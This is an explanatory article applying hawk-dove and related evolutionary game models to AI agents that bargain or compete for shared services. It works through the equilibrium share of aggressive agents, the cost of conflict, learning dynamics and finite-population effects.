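# Stable mixtures of aggressive and cooperative strategies among AI agents in bargaining and resource contention

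## Contests, strategies and what makes a mixture stable

When agents repeatedly compete for things that only one of them can fully have, some insist on the whole prize and others give way. Evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of the study of animal fights in the 1970s, deals with which of these strategies spread through a population and when both persist. A mixture of the two is stable if the population returns to the same proportions after a small disturbance. The theory applies wherever agents' payoffs depend on what the other side does and some process, genetic or not, makes strategies with higher payoffs more common. These conditions may hold for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that negotiate, book or buy on a user's behalf.

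Two such agents might haggle over a used bicycle. The buyer's agent may pay up to $1,000 and the seller's agent may accept anything above $800, so they are contesting the $200 in between. An agent that holds out for nearly all of it does very well against an easygoing one that accepts any price within its limit. Two easygoing agents settle at about $900. Two stubborn agents fail to make a sale, and both users have paid for computing time and must start again with somebody else.

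Another example is a hundred travel assistants that all call one booking service, which accepts sixty requests a minute and refuses the rest. An assistant that keeps resending its request immediately gets in ahead of those that wait. It therefore does very well if the other ninety-nine wait, but if all hundred keep resending, they can overload the service so that hardly any bookings go through.

In both cases aggression pays best while it is rare. Most of what follows comes from that one fact.

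### The hawk-dove game

The standard model goes back to *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), in which Maynard Smith and Price tried to explain why animals of the same species fight so mildly. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price thought the accepted explanation, that restraint protects the species, relied too heavily on selection between groups, so they looked for an advantage to the individual animal. They simulated contests between five strategies, including a "Hawk" that always attacks and a "Mouse" that flees as soon as its opponent attacks.

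The version now in general use, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), has two strategies. A hawk fights for the prize until it wins or gets hurt. A dove shares with another dove and retreats from a hawk. The prize is worth V, and losing a fight reduces an agent's payoff by C. The entries below are the payoffs to the agent whose strategy labels the row.

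| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win, so each gains V half the time and loses C half the time, for an average of (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes V, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves split V. The model assumes that C is larger than V, so hawks that fight each other lose on average. With V = 4 and C = 10, for instance, two hawks average −3 each, while a dove that backs down from a hawk gets 0, so backing down from a hawk is better than fighting it.

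The dove is "cooperative" only in this thin sense. It does nothing for anyone except decline to fight.

Any contest behaves in the same general way if taking everything has the highest payoff, followed by sharing, then giving way, then a clash. Economists and political scientists know this game as chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but a crash is worse. Another version is the snowdrift game. As EvoLudo, a website about evolutionary games, describes it, a blizzard traps two drivers on either side of a drift. If one shovels, both get home, and the one who stayed in the car avoided the work. If both stay in their cars, neither gets home. Shovelling corresponds to dove and staying in the car to hawk. People who study cooperation tend to prefer this version because it makes the yielding side look more like a contributor.

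The bicycle sale fits the same payoff order only if an impasse is worse than a bad deal. If another buyer were waiting and the seller's agent could walk away without loss, it would risk nothing by being stubborn with another stubborn agent and would have no reason to yield. The booking service differs in another way, because a hundred agents compete at once rather than in pairs. This changes the payoff calculation, but an agent still gains an advantage from being aggressive when few others are.

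### The invasion test

One direct way to test whether both strategies will persist is to start with a population made entirely of one type, add a few agents of the other, and check whether the newcomers earn more than the residents. Because the newcomers are few, agents of both types nearly always meet residents. The test therefore only requires comparing what a newcomer earns against a resident with what a resident earns against another resident.

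A few hawks in a population of doves earn V from nearly every contest, while the doves earn V/2, so hawks spread. A few doves among hawks also spread, because they earn 0 while the hawks earn (V − C)/2, which is negative. Each type does better when it is rare, so neither can take over completely. The hawks' advantage shrinks steadily as their share grows, so the two types earn the same at exactly one share of hawks, V/C.

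Both halves of the test have to come out this way, and there are well-known games in which they do not.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish action yields a higher payoff whatever the other side does. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) gives the example of two firms selling the same goods to a market worth 4. If both hold their prices, they get 2 each. Undercutting costs 1 and attracts all of the rival's customers, so a lone undercutter gets 3 and the rival gets 0. If both undercut, they get 1 each. Undercutting therefore spreads among price-holders, and once it is common, a lone price-holder gets 0 while everyone else gets 1. Holding prices dies out, even though each firm earns more when all hold. No mixture survives in a single round with random partners. The hawk-dove table turns into this game if C falls below V, because fighting a hawk then yields a higher payoff than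 retreating from one.

The stag hunt fails the test in the opposite way, because a newcomer of either type does worse than the residents. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) uses a version in which two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0, and hunting hare yields 3 regardless of what the other hunter does. When three quarters of the population hunt stag, both activities yield an average of 3, but this mixture is unstable. With slightly more stag hunters, hunting stag yields more than hunting hare and everyone ends up doing it, while with slightly fewer, everyone ends up hunting hare.

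| Game | A lone selfish agent among cooperators | A lone cooperator among selfish agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-dove (V = 4, C = 10) | earns 4, residents earn 2 | earns 0, residents earn −3 | both types persist |
| Prisoner's dilemma (price war) | earns 3, residents earn 2 | earns 0, residents earn 1 | only selfish agents remain |
| Stag hunt | earns 3, residents earn 4 | earns 0, residents earn 3 | the starting shares decide |

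In both hawk-dove and the prisoner's dilemma, aggression does better than cooperation against a cooperative opponent. Against an aggressive opponent, aggression still does better in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation does better in hawk-dove. Changing a single payoff can turn one game into the other. Easley and Kleinberg describe measurements that the biologists Turner and Chao made on two variants of a virus, one of which exploits chemical products that the other makes. Against exploiters, the exploiter scored 0.83 and the exploited variant scored 0.65, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Easley and Kleinberg then suppose that exploiters had scored 0.50 among themselves. In that case, the exploited variant would have done better when rare, and both variants would have persisted.

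That number is also the hard one to measure. When two lionesses face an intruder, each does better to hang back if her partner confronts it. It is much harder to establish what a lioness should do when her partner hangs back, and without knowing that, nobody can say which of the two games lions are playing. The same is true of AI agents. To tell whether a mixture is possible, one has to know how insistent agents fare against each other and how a yielding agent fares against them. Data on how an insistent agent fares against yielding ones is not enough, even if there is plenty of it.

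### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

Game theorists usually begin with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Hawk-dove has two obvious ones: the first player plays hawk and the second dove, or the reverse. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts no equilibria of this kind, which is right only if both players have to use the same strategy.) Neither equilibrium is much help in a population where agents meet at random and nothing distinguishes them, because two agents can't settle which of them is the "first player". A third equilibrium requires no roles, because both players choose hawk with the same probability.

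Being a Nash equilibrium is not enough for stability, however, because it allows ties. A newcomer that earns exactly as much as the residents gives them no advantage over it. Maynard Smith and Price therefore introduced a stricter idea, the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: roughly, a strategy such that, once most of the population uses it, no rare alternative does better. For the exact version, write E(S, T) for the payoff to strategy S against strategy T. Then S is an ESS if, for every other strategy T, one of two conditions holds:

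1. E(S, S) > E(T, S), or
2. E(S, S) = E(T, S), and in addition E(S, T) > E(T, T).

The first condition covers the ordinary case, in which a newcomer meets almost only residents and does worse against them than they do against each other. The second applies when the newcomer does equally well against residents. Such newcomers can become common enough by chance to start meeting each other, so residents must do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

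The tie-breaker matters in borderline cases. If C equals V, a hawk and a dove both earn 0 against a hawk. But a hawk earns V against a dove, where another dove would earn only V/2, so hawk meets the second condition and takes over. A mixture therefore lasts only if C is greater than V. The 1973 simulations included another borderline case, a "Retaliator" that fights only if attacked. Maynard Smith and Price called it an ESS while noting that Mouse did equally well, but it narrowly fails to meet their own formal definition. Mouse and Retaliator never attack each other, and every contest among them averages 29.0, so nothing prevents Mouse from drifting into a population of Retaliators.

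The stability of the hawk-dove mixture depends entirely on the second condition. When the population plays hawk with exactly the equilibrium probability, hawk, dove and every random combination of the two earn the same against it, so every rival ties with the residents on the first condition. Easley and Kleinberg work through a numerical example and find that the residents' advantage on the second condition is a perfect square, so it is positive against any rival that plays hawk with a different probability.

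However, "every rival" includes only the strategies on the list. The simulations also included "Bully", which attacks but backs down from an opponent that keeps fighting back. Against Mouse, Bully averaged 80.0, the same as Hawk. Against Hawk, Bully averaged 4.9, while Hawk averaged −19.5 against other Hawks. Bully therefore does better than Hawk in any population of Hawks and Mice. When Hawk and Mouse earn the same, Bully does better than both and can invade. So a mixture that is stable with two strategies may not survive a third, and AI agents have far more than two ways to behave in a negotiation. Any claim that a mixture of their strategies is stable should list the alternatives it was stable against.

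### Two things "mixture" can mean

If 40 per cent of actions in a market are aggressive, this could mean that 40 per cent of the agents always insist and the rest never do, or that every agent insists 40 per cent of the time. In the basic model, both arrangements give the same average payoffs and the same frequency of clashes. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that in contests without injury, where whoever holds out longer wins, a stable population must either contain different types or consist of individuals that vary their behaviour from contest to contest.

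AI agents could produce either arrangement. One company might sell shopping agents tuned to drive hard bargains while another sells agents tuned to close deals quickly. Or everyone might use the same model, with enough randomness in its output that the same instructions produce a tough opening on one occasion and a soft one on the next. The overall share of aggressive actions could be the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to follow individual agents through many contests to tell them apart.

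As Easley and Kleinberg point out, the equivalence also holds only as long as nobody can tell in advance who will play what. If agents can see which company's product they are facing, they can recognise fixed types and adjust to them, whereas a randomising agent's next move stays uncertain. The equivalence may fail in small groups too, because no agent meets itself. In a group of ten with five fixed hawks, each hawk faces four hawks among its nine possible opponents and each dove faces five, whereas ten identical randomisers all face the same odds.

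Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, analysed a series of models, ending with a hawk-dove game in a finite population. They concluded that natural selection does distinguish, in subtle ways, between a mix of pure strategists and a population whose members each randomise. Which one it favours is less clear. In the simulations of *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, finite populations settled on a single randomising strategy much less often than earlier work had reported, and the result varied with the population's size and initial strategies. These findings are not enough to assume that a market of AI agents will end up with one arrangement rather than the other.

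### What selection means for AI agents

Successful strategies spread among animals because the animals that use them leave more offspring. AI agents do not breed, so successful strategies must spread among them some other way. Easley and Kleinberg mention two ways this happens among people: copying others who have done well, and learning from one's own successes and failures.

The mix of strategies among AI agents can change in at least three ways. First, users can switch products. If one shopping agent gets better prices, more people adopt it and its way of bargaining becomes more common, although no individual agent has changed. Second, developers can reward a model for good results in training, so that its next version insists more or less often. This changes the behavior of every copy that receives the update. Third, agents that remember earlier dealings or can see how others fared can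 adapt or imitate while in use.

The mathematics carries over reasonably well from biology to learning agents. Jansson notes that when many agents learn by reinforcement, repeating what has earned rewards, their combined behaviour approximates the replicator equation. Under this equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. He also warns that fitness is not well defined outside biology, because it depends on context and has several dimensions.

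If nobody switches strategy, retrains or adapts, the mixture in a market just reflects what developers released. It may stay the same for years without being stable in the relevant sense. Finding both kinds of agent together, in a market or in an experiment with language models, is therefore weak evidence of stability. Testing for it requires changing the proportions of each kind and checking whether they return to their earlier values.

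Jansson's warning about fitness also matters in practice, because selection works on the payoffs that users and developers measure, which may differ from those in the table. For example, a developer might score a haggling agent by its average gain on completed sales. Two hawks never complete a sale, so the average leaves out their clashes and counts only a hawk's sales with doves, where it takes the full prize. A dove gets half the prize from another dove and nothing from a hawk. Hawks therefore score higher whatever C is, and training on this score pushes the population towards all hawks, even when C is greater than the value of the prize.

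## How the prize and the cost of conflict set the aggressive share

To find the share of hawks at which both types earn the same, suppose that a fraction p of the agents are hawks and that opponents meet at random. A hawk then meets another hawk with probability p and a dove with probability 1 − p, so its average payoff is

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V.

A dove gets nothing from hawks and V/2 from other doves, for an average of

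(1 − p)V/2.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the hawk's advantage, (V − Cp)/2. The V/2 is the extra prize a hawk expects to gain against any opponent. Against a dove, it gets the whole prize instead of half, and against another hawk, it gets an even chance of the prize instead of nothing. But a hawk also has an even chance of losing C whenever it meets another hawk, so its expected loss is Cp/2, which grows with the share of hawks.

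The gain and the loss cancel out when Cp = V, so

p* = V/C.

If C is smaller than V, a hawk does better than a dove would even when everyone else is a hawk, so everyone ends up aggressive. *Evolution of Aggression in Consumer-Resource Models* (Galanthay, Křivan and colleagues, 2023) derives both results from the replicator equation. The share of hawks depends only on the ratio of V to C, so a $2 prize with a $10 cost of conflict leads to the same share as a $2,000 prize with a $10,000 cost.

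### An example with 20 per cent hawks

If the prize V is 2 and the cost of conflict C is 10, two hawks that meet average −4 each, a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 while the dove gets nothing, and two doves get 1 each. The equilibrium share of hawks is V/C = 2/10, or 20 per cent.

Over ten contests, a hawk in this population meets two hawks and eight doves on average. It loses a total of 8 against the hawks and gains 16 against the doves, for a net gain of 8. A dove gets nothing against the two hawks and 1 against each of the eight doves, so it also gains 8. Both types average 0.8 per contest. If every agent were a dove, they would all average 1.0.

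At the equilibrium share, no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour. The University of Florida course notes *The Hawk-Dove Game* include a simulation of this for V = 1 and C = 2, where the equilibrium share of hawks is 50 per cent. One player tries different probabilities of playing hawk, with 10,000 rounds for each. The player does best by never playing hawk when 70 per cent of its opponents play hawk, and by always playing hawk when 30 per cent do. At 50 per cent, every probability yields the same payoff.

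The agent's choice does affect the others, though. In the example with 20 per cent hawks, suppose one dove becomes a hawk. A dove that meets it now gets 0 instead of 1, and a hawk that meets it averages −4 instead of 2. Since four in five of its opponents are doves, the switch lowers its opponents' average payoff by 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 per contest, the full value of the prize, while the agent that switched gains nothing.

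Hawks could still invade a population of doves, gaining individually at the group's expense. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) compares selecting for hawks to an example from poultry breeding. When breeders selected individual quail that laid many eggs in shared housing, the resulting groups did significantly worse than when breeders selected whole groups, because individual selection had also favoured aggression. A developer that keeps whichever negotiating agent earned the most in a shared market could make the same mistake.

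### Conflict wastes the most when its cost equals the prize

In the basic model, the only waste comes from fights between hawks. Two hawks meet in a fraction p² of contests, and one of them loses C, so the average loss per contest is Cp². If C is below V, every agent is a hawk and every contest is a fight, so the loss is C. If C is above V, p is V/C, so the loss is V²/C. The loss therefore rises with C until C equals V, then falls as C increases further.

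Together, the two agents in a contest receive V minus this loss, so the average payoff is (V − Cp²)/2. The figures below use V = 2.

| Cost of conflict (C) | Share of hawks | Contests that are fights | Loss per contest | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

When C = 2, the agents fight over every prize and lose as much as they win, so their average payoff is zero. The average payoff is 0.5 both when C = 1, where the agents always fight but lose little in each fight, and when C = 4, where they fight only a quarter of the time but lose much more in each fight.

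Assuming C is greater than V, Trimmer and colleagues conclude that a higher cost of conflict always increases agents' average payoff once they have adjusted. When C is less than V, a higher cost deters no one and only increases the losses from each fight. If C starts at 1, raising it to anything less than 4 leaves the agents worse off. A designer who tried a modest increase and saw losses grow might conclude that deterrence doesn't work, when the increase was just too small.

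Conversely, making fights milder can leave the agents worse off. Suppose that C is 10 and a marketplace halves it by finding each agent a new partner immediately after a failed negotiation. The share of hawks doubles to 40 per cent, so fights rise from 4 to 16 per cent of contests. Each fight does half as much damage, so the total loss doubles, and the average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.6. To make the agents better off than before, the marketplace would have to cut C from 10 to below 0.4, where they would all be hawks but their fights would do little damage.

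In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) found that at equilibrium the share of hawks multiplied by the cost of losing a fight always equals the value of the prize. If fights become more dangerous, the share of hawks falls by just enough to keep this product constant, so fights become rarer. The finding did not support a hypothesis they had considered, that evolution minimises the cost of fights.

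These results hold only once the share of hawks has had time to adjust. Right after the marketplace halves the cost, 20 per cent of agents are still hawks, and the average payoff rises from 0.8 to 0.9. It falls to 0.6 as more agents become hawks, so a trial that ended in the first week would make the change look like a success.

### A bigger prize can leave everyone poorer

Raising V gives agents more to win, but more of them fight over it. When C is greater than V, the average payoff at equilibrium is (1 − V/C)V/2. Trimmer and colleagues show that this increases with V only up to V = C/2, where half of the agents are hawks. Beyond that, the losses from additional fights exceed the gain from the bigger prize.

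With C = 2, for example, the average payoff rises from 0.1875 when the prize is 0.5 to 0.25 when it is 1, then falls to 0.1875 at 1.5 and 0 at 2. Above 2, the average payoff rises again because every agent is already a hawk, so a bigger prize can't increase their share. Moving AI agents from low-value to high-value negotiations could therefore make their users worse off on average, even if each agent responds to the new stakes as well as it can.

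### The formula for any four payoffs

Many contests don't fit the table with V and C exactly. Write T for what a hawk gets against a dove, R for what a dove gets against a dove, S for what a dove gets against a hawk, and P for what a hawk gets against a hawk. Against doves, hawks do better than doves by T − R. Against hawks, doves do better than hawks by S − P. The two types earn the same when (1 − p)(T − R) = p(S − P), so

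p* = (T − R)/((T − R) + (S − P)).

*A Simple Game*, from the College of the Holy Cross, gives an equivalent formula in which the ratio of hawks to doves is (T − R)/(S − P). Both differences must be positive, which is the same condition as the invasion test. In the basic model, T − R is V/2 and S − P is (C − V)/2, so the hawk share is again V/C.

The general formula also shows that the cost of conflict should include the winner's cost as well as the loser's. In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019), both incur a cost. If two hawks are equally likely to win, each has the same expected payoff as in the basic model with C equal to the sum of the two costs.

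When two AI agents reach an impasse, neither wins the prize. If a failed negotiation costs each agent k, and an agent that gives way to a stubborn one gains nothing, then T − R is V/2 and S − P is k, so the share of hawks is V/(V + 2k). This is V/C with C = V + 2k, so the lost prize counts as part of the cost of conflict. Cooperative agents therefore persist whenever k is positive, however small it is compared with the prize.

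Easygoing agents may be few. In the bicycle sale, buyer and seller were contesting $200. If an impasse costs each side $25, 80 per cent of agents are stubborn at equilibrium and 64 per cent of negotiations fail. The average agent gains $20, compared with $100 if all were easygoing. If an impasse costs each side $100, half of the agents are stubborn at equilibrium, a quarter of negotiations fail, and the average gain is $50.

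The payoff for giving way matters just as much. In their simulations, Maynard Smith and Price usually awarded 60 points for winning and 0 for retreating unhurt, and deducted 100 for a serious injury. They noted that if retreating also lost 100 points, Hawk would become the best strategy. With even odds, a fight between two hawks is worth −20 on average, which is worse than retreating for 0 but better than retreating for −100. The changed payoffs would describe an animal that has only one fight in its life and must win it to reproduce. An AI agent might face similar payoffs if its user must have a particular seat on a particular flight.

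### When yielding agents waste time

So far, two doves have split the prize at no cost. But two polite negotiating agents might exchange thirty messages before settling on the obvious price. If this costs each of them t, the payoff R falls to V/2 − t, and the equilibrium share of hawks becomes

p* = (V + 2t)/(C + 2t).

An example from the College of the Holy Cross uses a prize (V) of 50, an injury cost (C) of 100 and a display cost of 10. Display between animals corresponds to haggling between agents. The display cost raises the share of hawks from half of the population to 70/120, or about 58 per cent. Slow negotiation between doves makes aggression more attractive because a hawk that meets a dove gets the prize without haggling. The condition for doves to survive is still that C exceeds V, because it depends only on how each type does against hawks.

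Haggling changes which population would be best for everyone. The University of Vermont's *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Group Versus Individual Selection* (2020), an exercise for biology students, aims to show that a population of doves has a higher average payoff than any mixture. That is true if t is zero, but if haggling lowers payoffs, a few hawks raise the average by reducing the time spent on it. In the Holy Cross example, the average payoff is 15 with all doves and about 16.7 if one agent in six is a hawk. The equilibrium share of hawks, 58 per cent, is still far too high for the group, with an average payoff of only 6.25.

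### What the formula assumes

In *The basic model*, a chapter first published in 1982, Maynard Smith (2012) admits that he was unaware of many of his assumptions when he first wrote on the subject. Four of them matter most here: opponents are equally strong, they meet at random, they respond to the true payoffs, and each contest is independent of the others.

The assumption of equal strength is the least plausible, as the College of the Holy Cross also says. Among AI agents, the stronger side might have better information, a faster connection or more money to spend on computing. Suppose an agent wins a fraction w of its fights. Fighting a hawk is then worth wV − (1 − w)C on average, which is better than retreating if w is greater than C/(V + C). For V = 2 and C = 10, this threshold is 83 per cent. An agent that wins more often than that should always fight, even if all its opponents are hawks.

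Smaller differences in strength matter too. When 20 per cent of opponents are hawks, a dove earns 0.8 whatever its strength. An agent that wins 60 per cent of its fights earns 1.04 as a hawk, and one that wins 40 per cent earns 0.56. Agents that know their own strength are therefore no longer indifferent between the two strategies, and the stronger ones tend to insist while the weaker ones tend to yield. Agents that know nothing about their strength have to assume even odds, so the share of hawks stays at V/C.

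An advantage in strength matters less when a contest depends more on luck. *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* uses a formula in which the chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−d/a)), where d is the difference in strength between the opponents and a measures how much luck is involved. To pass the 83 per cent threshold, an agent needs a lead of about 1.6 times a. In a contest that depends mostly on luck, hardly any agent has such a lead, so V/C remains a reasonable approximation.

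Strength can also change over time. In the model of Király and colleagues, fighting ability evolves along with behaviour and affects both the odds of winning and the severity of injuries. In their worked example, with a prize of 1, ability settles at 5/8 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the animals are then equally able, so the odds are even again. The cost of losing is 4, and each animal plays hawk a quarter of the time. Similarly, if every developer improved its negotiating agent by the same amount, the agents could clash as often as before, as long as V and C stayed the same.

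Random pairing matters because a hawk's losses depend on how often it meets other hawks, rather than how many exist. If hawks meet each other more often than chance would predict, they incur C more often and fewer of them can persist. The assumption that each contest stands alone excludes reputation. If opponents remember that an agent backed down, they may demand more from it later, which would reduce the payoff for yielding.

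The agents may also misjudge the payoffs. Suppose the true values are V = 2 and C = 10, but all agents act as though C were 5. They play hawk 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, and their average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If they all act as though C were 20, they play hawk only 10 per cent of the time and average 0.95, which is more than they would earn if they knew the true value. This advantage is unlikely to last under selection. When only 10 per cent of opponents are hawks, a hawk earns 0.5 more per contest than a dove, so more aggressive agents will spread whether or not anyone corrects the estimate.

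Trimmer and colleagues studied agents whose behaviour fits an outdated prize. They start with a prize of V = 1 and a conflict cost of C = 2, so that half of all actions are aggressive and everyone averages 0.25, and then halve the prize. If the population consists of fixed types, hawks now average −0.125 and doves 0.125. If every individual randomises with the old probability, each averages 0. If individuals notice the change and play hawk a quarter of the time, they average 0.1875. A population of fixed types can therefore look the same as a population of randomisers until conditions change, when the losses fall on the hawks if types are fixed and on everybody if individuals randomise. An AI agent trained on last year's prices could also behave in a way that fits an outdated prize, even if its reasoning is sound.

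Even when gains and losses are measured correctly, behaviour may depend on how large they are relative to a player's current wealth. *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* makes this assumption and finds that the equilibrium share of hawks is lower than V/C, and that some doves persist even when V is greater than C. A player with little wealth can do better by yielding, even where fighting is the better choice in the standard model. By analogy, an agent that has to stop working when its budget runs out should take fewer risks than one with a large reserve.

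Biologists have had trouble testing the formula because V and C are hard to measure. Galanthay and colleagues attribute this partly to timing, since gains and losses happen all at once in the basic model, but animals need time to fight and to eat the food they win. Trimmer and colleagues mention one comparison, in social spiders, where aggression appears to be less common than the standard model predicts, perhaps because the spiders' behaviour also benefits their colony. Some of the measurements are easier for AI agents, because logs can record how many messages a failed negotiation took and what the computing cost. But calculating k also requires knowing what the user would have gained from the next-best deal, which logs don't record.

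## How a population reaches the mixture or loses it

At a share of V/C, hawks and doves earn the same, but a population that starts at some other share also has to get there. The replicator equation, which compares each strategy's payoff with the population average, gives the direction and speed of the change. Hawks are part of that average, so a hawk's advantage over it is only 1 − p times its advantage over a dove, which is (V − Cp)/2. The share of hawks therefore changes at the rate

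dp/dt = p(1 − p)(V − Cp)/2.

With V = 2 and C = 10, the hawk share p changes at a rate of p(1 − p)(1 − 5p). If half of the agents are hawks, their share falls at a rate of 0.375 per unit of time. The unit could be a week or a year, depending on how quickly users and developers respond to payoffs. Recalculating the rate every half unit gives hawk shares of 50, 31, 25, 23, 22 and 21 per cent, so most of the adjustment happens early.

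As long as both types are present, p(1 − p) is positive, and the direction of change depends only on V − Cp. Hawks become more common below V/C and less common above it. The share also stands still at 0 and at 1, because a type with no members has nothing to grow from, but adding a few members is enough to start it moving towards V/C. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, confirm that the equation leads to the mixture from every start that includes both types. (This holds for a single population. If buyers' agents and sellers' agents adapt as two separate populations, nearly every start ends with one side all hawks and the other all doves, according to *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (2021).)

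Rare types take a while to become noticeable. If one agent in a thousand is a hawk, the hawks need about 5.4 units of time to reach 10 per cent of the population. That is longer than the fall from 50 to 21 per cent, so a short trial could easily miss a successful invasion.

### When many agents update at once

The replicator equation assumes that the share changes continuously and that payoffs adjust to it immediately. Near the equilibrium, the gap between the actual share and V/C closes at a rate of p*(1 − p*)C/2 times its size, which is 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.8 in the example. If the agents instead update only at intervals of length h, using payoffs from before the update, each update multiplies a small gap by 1 − 0.8h. When h is below 1.25, the share approaches the equilibrium without passing it. Between 1.25 and 2.5, the share jumps past the equilibrium but lands closer to it each time. Above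 2.5, it lands further away each time and never settles.

A developer that retrains all its negotiating agents every quarter on the previous quarter's logs takes steps of this kind. If hawks were rare in the logs, insisting worked well, so every agent learns to insist more, and the next quarter they negotiate with each other.

The step length depends on how strongly agents respond to payoffs and how long they wait. The table shows results for exponential weights, a standard learning algorithm that multiplies the odds of playing hawk by e^(h × the hawk's payoff advantage) at each update. The population starts with 50 per cent hawks, with V still at 2 and C at 10.

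| Step length (h) | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 32% | 26% | 23% | 22% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 19% | 21% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.2% | 11% | 42% | 1% | 30% | 6% |

The average of the seven shares in the last row is 20 per cent, exactly as the formula predicts, because under exponential weights the hawks' advantages and disadvantages have to cancel out over time unless one type dies out. The average alone doesn't show that the population has not settled. The frequency of fights depends on the square of the hawk share, so fights make up 7.5 per cent of contests on average, instead of the 4 per cent expected if the share stayed at 20 per cent, and the average payoff is 0.62 instead of 0.80.

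Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare exponential weights with two other rules that approach the replicator equation as steps get shorter. They prove that exponential weights become chaotic if the step is long enough, unless the equilibrium is exactly half hawks, in which case the share of hawks ends up alternating between two values. Chaos here means that two populations that start with slightly different shares can repeatedly come close together and drift apart.

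Another rule they study is imitation, in which an agent compares itself with a random other agent and, if that agent earns more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Imitation can also cycle, but only if the equilibrium share of hawks is between a third and two thirds. If the equilibrium share is 20 per cent, the population settles at every valid step length. Steps longer than 1.25 aren't valid because they would take a population with 60 per cent hawks to a negative share of hawks. The last rule is reproduction in proportion to payoff, which never overshoots, however long the step, as long as no payoff is negative. So even when hawks and doves are the only strategies, whether a population settles depends on the update rule and step length as well as on V and C.

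When agents update at intervals, the absolute size of the stakes matters as well as the ratio V/C. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying every payoff by the same number only speeds up the replicator equation, although the language models tested did behave differently when payoffs were rescaled. With updates at intervals, the extra speed can keep the share from settling. Under exponential weights, a step of 1 settles when V = 2 and C = 10. If V = 8 and C = 40, the same step has the effect of a step of 4, and the share swings as in the last row of the table.

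Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, found cycles and then chaos when they raised payoffs in what they class as a snowdrift game. They plot cycles for payoffs that give a cooperator more against a defector than against another cooperator, unlike in hawk-dove. But scaling up the payoffs in an ordinary hawk-dove game with half hawks at equilibrium has the same effect.

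Selection can be too abrupt to maintain any mixture. Ficici and Pollack's *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies* re-examined simulations in which Fogel and colleagues had started populations of 60 to 6,000 agents at the hawk-dove equilibrium, 58 per cent hawks, and watched them move away from it. Fogel and colleagues attributed this to the finite number of agents, but Ficici and Pollack attributed it to the selection rule, which replaced the worst-scoring half of the population with copies of the best-scoring half. If hawks made up 55 per cent of the population, they earned slightly more than doves and filled the entire top half, so the next generation was all hawks, as it would have been in an infinite population.

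With an equilibrium of 20 per cent hawks, this rule eliminates the hawks instead. Suppose 15 per cent of agents are hawks and every agent plays every other. The hawks earn more than the doves, so they all make the top half and their share doubles to 30 per cent. Now the doves earn more, and there are enough of them to fill the top half, so no hawks are left. A developer that ranks its agents and keeps the better half would lose the aggressive ones in two rounds, and any new hawk could then invade the population.

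### Copying one agent at a time

Users who switch agents one by one make small steps, so overshoot is less of a concern. A common model of such switching is the Fermi rule, which allows for mistakes. An agent compares itself with a randomly chosen other agent and copies it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other agent earns and β is how strongly agents respond to the difference. With half hawks, hawks average −1 and doves 0.5. If β is 1, a hawk that looks at a dove copies it 82 per cent of the time, while a dove that looks at a hawk copies it 18 per cent of the time. The share of hawks falls until both types earn the same, which is still at 20 per cent. If β is zero, every comparison is a coin toss and the share drifts at random.

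However, this equilibrium depends on agents comparing average payoffs. Suppose instead that they compare only their latest contests and always copy whoever got more. A hawk that meets a dove or wins a fight gets 2, which is more than any dove gets. It does worse than a dove only if it loses a fight, which happens in a fraction p/2 of its contests, or at most half. Hawks therefore do better in most comparisons at every share below 100 per cent, and they take over even though C is five times V, because the comparison ignores how much they lose when they lose a fight. People who choose a shopping agent because a friend's agent just got a great deal are making roughly this comparison.

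### Losing a type by chance

In a small population, chance also affects the mixture. The Moran process, a model from population genetics, keeps the number of agents fixed at N. At each step, one agent copies itself, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. The process requires positive payoffs, so each agent also receives a base payoff. The hawk share tends to move towards the equilibrium, but chance can still remove the last hawk. Without new variants, a lost type cannot return, so the population eventually loses one type or the other.

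A finite population may take a very long time to lose a mixture. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring (2006) calculated how long a type that starts with a single agent takes, when it succeeds, to spread through a population of N agents. If both types always earn the same, the average is N(N − 1) steps, or 9,900 for a hundred agents. In games where only one type can persist, the time grows roughly as N times the logarithm of N. But if each type does better when it is rare, the time grows exponentially with N.

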